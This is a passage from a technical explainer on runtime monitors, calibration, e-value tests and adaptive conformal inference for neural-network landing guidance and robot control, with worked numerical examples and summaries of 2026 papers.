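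The unfamiliar images were crops from flights that had been falsely detected as runways. Good results on these provide little evidence that the score would also flag fog, a dirty lens or a new type of runway. New runways may be especially hard to flag, because the score is computed from the network's uncertainty estimates, which were far too small on runways absent from its training data. Balduzzi and colleagues mention using only the disagreement among the four networks, but they evaluate only the full score.

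A detector that scores each image separately also can't reveal a change in how often each condition occurs. If dusk approaches rise from 0.1% to 5% of operations, each dusk image may still fall within the range the detector accepts.

### Calibrating with the monitor in place

The valid images that the detector wrongly rejected showed runways that were hard to see, very far away or very close. Accepted images are therefore not a random sample of valid ones, so an error bound calibrated on all valid images may not hold for them.

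Suppose a bound has a 10% miss rate on 1,000 calibration images. The network outputs a large uncertainty for 200 of them. It overestimates the uncertainty on these images, so the bound misses only 4 of them, compared with 96 of the other 800. If the monitor rejects the 200 uncertain images, the miss rate among accepted images rises to 12%.

The miss rate among accepted images is at most the overall miss rate divided by the share accepted. With 96.4% accepted, a 10% miss rate can rise to only 10.4% on average, but it can rise much more where the monitor rejects many images, such as at long range. To avoid this, the developer sets the monitor's threshold on separate data, runs the calibration images through the monitor and computes the bound from the images it accepts. If the threshold changes later, the developer has to calibrate again.

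The simulation of the filter must also account for how rejected frames are distributed over time. Rejecting 3.6% of 540 frames removes about 19. These hardly matter if they are scattered over the approach, but if they are consecutive, the filter has no measurement for three seconds.

Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, calibrate on selected data in a similar way. Their robot uses a camera to follow another, and its errors grow as the leader nears the edge of the image. They sort the robot's position estimates into three groups by how close they are to the camera's limits, and use 450 runs to calibrate an error limit for each group. They group by estimated position because the true position isn't available in operation. The robot succeeded in 95 of 100 simulated trials, compared with 73 when it used a single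 cautious limit. The guarantee is only 44%, because the groups' permitted miss rates of 1%, 10% and 45% add up to 56%.

### Alarms from the filter

The Kalman filter can also serve as a monitor. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the filter's computed uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and checking its innovations, which are the differences between measurements and predictions.

In the earlier altitude example, the measurement has a standard deviation of 8 metres, the prediction has one of 4, and K is 0.2. The innovation's standard deviation is then √80, or 8.9 metres. An alarm set at 3.3 standard deviations sounds falsely on about one frame in 1,000. If the network's altitude estimate jumps by 36 metres, the innovation is about four standard deviations, and the alarm will probably sound within a few frames. It has to sound early because the filter moves towards the wrong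 measurements, and after ten frames the average innovation has fallen to 4 metres.

If the error grows by 0.1 metres per frame, it reaches 36 metres after a minute. The filter follows this drift so closely that the innovations shift by only 0.5 metres on average, or 0.06 standard deviations. Even the average of all 360 innovations has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the shift is hard to tell from chance, although the altitude estimate is wrong by nearly 36 metres by the end. If the filter also estimated vertical speed, it would treat the drift as real motion and the innovations would shift even less.

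Detecting such a drift requires an independent reference, such as satellite navigation. For autonomous landing, Balduzzi and colleagues call for an independent monitor that checks the guidance against other sensors.

False alarms are also a problem. If one frame in 1,000 triggered a false alarm, and frames were independent, 42% of approaches would have at least one. A higher threshold prevents most false alarms but also misses smaller errors.

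### Tests that allow continuous checking

Sequential tests based on e-values limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole period of operation. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from data, with an expected value of at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a 1-dollar bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against it. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the e-value reaches 1/δ is at most δ if the hypothesis is true.

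A tester who bets again at every step multiplies the results together. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the product *ever* reaches 1/δ is still at most δ, by Ville's inequality. The tester can therefore check after every frame and stop at any time.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives an example of testing the hypothesis that an error exceeds its limit with probability at least 10% at every step, whatever happened before. The evidence against the hypothesis starts at 1. Each step within the limit multiplies it by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. If the probability is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. After 62 steps without an exceedance, the evidence passes 20, and the tester can reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence. The test doesn't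 require successive errors to be independent.

Each exceedance increases the number of clean steps needed by about 12. With the largest permitted bet, 29 clean steps would be enough, the same as in an ordinary zero-failure test, but one exceedance would permanently reduce the evidence to zero. Trakas and colleagues therefore average over several bet sizes.

The test can serve as an alarm if the bet is reversed, so that evidence grows when large errors are too frequent. Suppose that at most 1% of approaches should have an error above some bound. The operator starts the evidence at 1, then multiplies it by 5 after each approach whose error exceeds the bound and by 0.96 after each other approach. If the alarm is raised when the evidence reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the true rate of errors above the bound is 5% from the start of the test, the average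 number of approaches before the alarm is between 73 and 112.

If the rate rises only later, detection can take much longer, because the evidence of a problem shrinks while the rate is still acceptable. The operator should therefore start new tests regularly and divide the permitted false-alarm probability among them. The operator also needs to know the true error of each approach, for example from satellite navigation.

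### What the robot experiment certifies

Trakas and colleagues use such tests to certify a safety margin instead of raising an alarm. In their simulation, a robot crosses a maze, and its controller allows a margin for errors in its model of the robot's motion. The controller starts with a large margin known to be safe and tests smaller ones as the robot moves. A margin fails at a step if the robot's safety falls short of the prediction by more than that margin.

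A certificate means the risk of failure was below a chosen limit at some moment during the test. It doesn't identify that moment or show that the risk is still low. In an example with simulated share prices, the risk of a certified margin later rose above the limit again. The controller therefore uses a margin only if its risk can't have risen by more than a fixed buffer since the test. This requires a known bound on how fast the risk can change, and setting that bound presents the same difficulty as choosing the size of a distribution shift.

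With 80% confidence, the risk is then at most 30% at every step of the run. This is a weak guarantee of safety over a whole run, because the paper's bound on the probability of leaving the safe region reaches 100% within five steps after the initial large-margin period ends.

### Error limits that adjust during operation

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, responds to a shift by changing the error limit. The working miss rate αₜ, which sets the width of the interval, changes after each step by

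αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target, γ is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A success raises it by 0.5 points.

Adding up these changes over T steps shows that the average miss rate differs from the target by (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), where αₜ₊₁ is the value after step T. Once αₜ reaches zero, the interval is infinitely wide and can't miss, so αₜ can't fall much further. Over 540 frames, starting at 10%, the average miss rate therefore stays below 11%, however the images change.

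This guarantee covers the average over time, not any particular moment, so the misses may fall mainly in the hardest part of the approach. The method can also meet its target with useless intervals. For example, after three misses in a row at the start, the interval is infinitely wide for more than a second. The method also needs the true value after every frame, and a landing aid that had this from another sensor could use that sensor for guidance. The limits of Suganda and Hu are called adaptive, but they vary with the robot's estimated position and are not updated after calibration.

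Trakas and colleagues compared their certified margins with this method and with quantile tracking, which adjusts the margin directly. Both aim for an average failure rate of 30%. The table covers 200 simulated runs per method. A step breaks the safety condition if the robot loses its safety reserve faster than permitted, which doesn't necessarily mean it collides with something.

| Method | Average margin, relative to the largest | Steps that broke the safety condition | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% at least once |
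|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin throughout | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Certified, simple limit on risk changes | 0.97 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified, most detailed limit on risk changes | 0.52 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.22 | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 8.0% | 65.5% |

Certification and quantile tracking had similar average margins, but only certification kept the risk within 30% throughout, and this required detailed knowledge of the obstacles and disturbances. With the simple limit, the robot could hardly reduce its margin.

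### Can a monitor replace assurance of the network?

Some engineers would rely mainly on a monitor and leave the network largely unproven. F3269-17, a standard from the American organization ASTM, describes such a design for unmanned aircraft. A trusted monitor checks a complex function, and a trusted switch transfers control to a simple recovery function when the monitor detects danger.

Runtime monitoring is attractive because developers need to prove only the simple parts of the system. Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system in which a neural network follows the centreline and a monitor can stop the aircraft. The monitor can do so if satellite and inertial navigation show the aircraft too far off course, if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network, or if the images look unfamiliar. The designers don't trust the check for unfamiliar images enough to rely on it for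 safety.

Cima and colleagues accept this design where it is possible but object to it as a general substitute for assurance. A simple safe action may not exist. For example, stopping on a runway can put an aircraft in more danger than continuing to move. Recognizing danger can also be as hard as the original task, as it is when the task is detecting other traffic, and the effort might then be better spent on improving the network. Switching between controllers can create new hazards. Even a perfect monitor shows only that the system detects the network's failures, not that the network does its job.

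They therefore want a high assurance level for the network, filter and detector together, and adding an external monitor can't lower that level. They leave open whether future rules should give some credit for such a monitor.

The objection about safe actions is weaker for the landing aid, because a pilot can take over and an aircraft can usually go around. How much credit a monitor deserves depends mainly on whether it fails at the same time as the network. If the guidance is wrong on 1 approach in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those cases, an undetected failure occurs on 1 approach in a million. If haze causes the network's errors and also blinds a camera-based monitor, the rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000. Haze doesn't affect satellite navigation, so a check against it deserves more credit than a second program that uses the same images.
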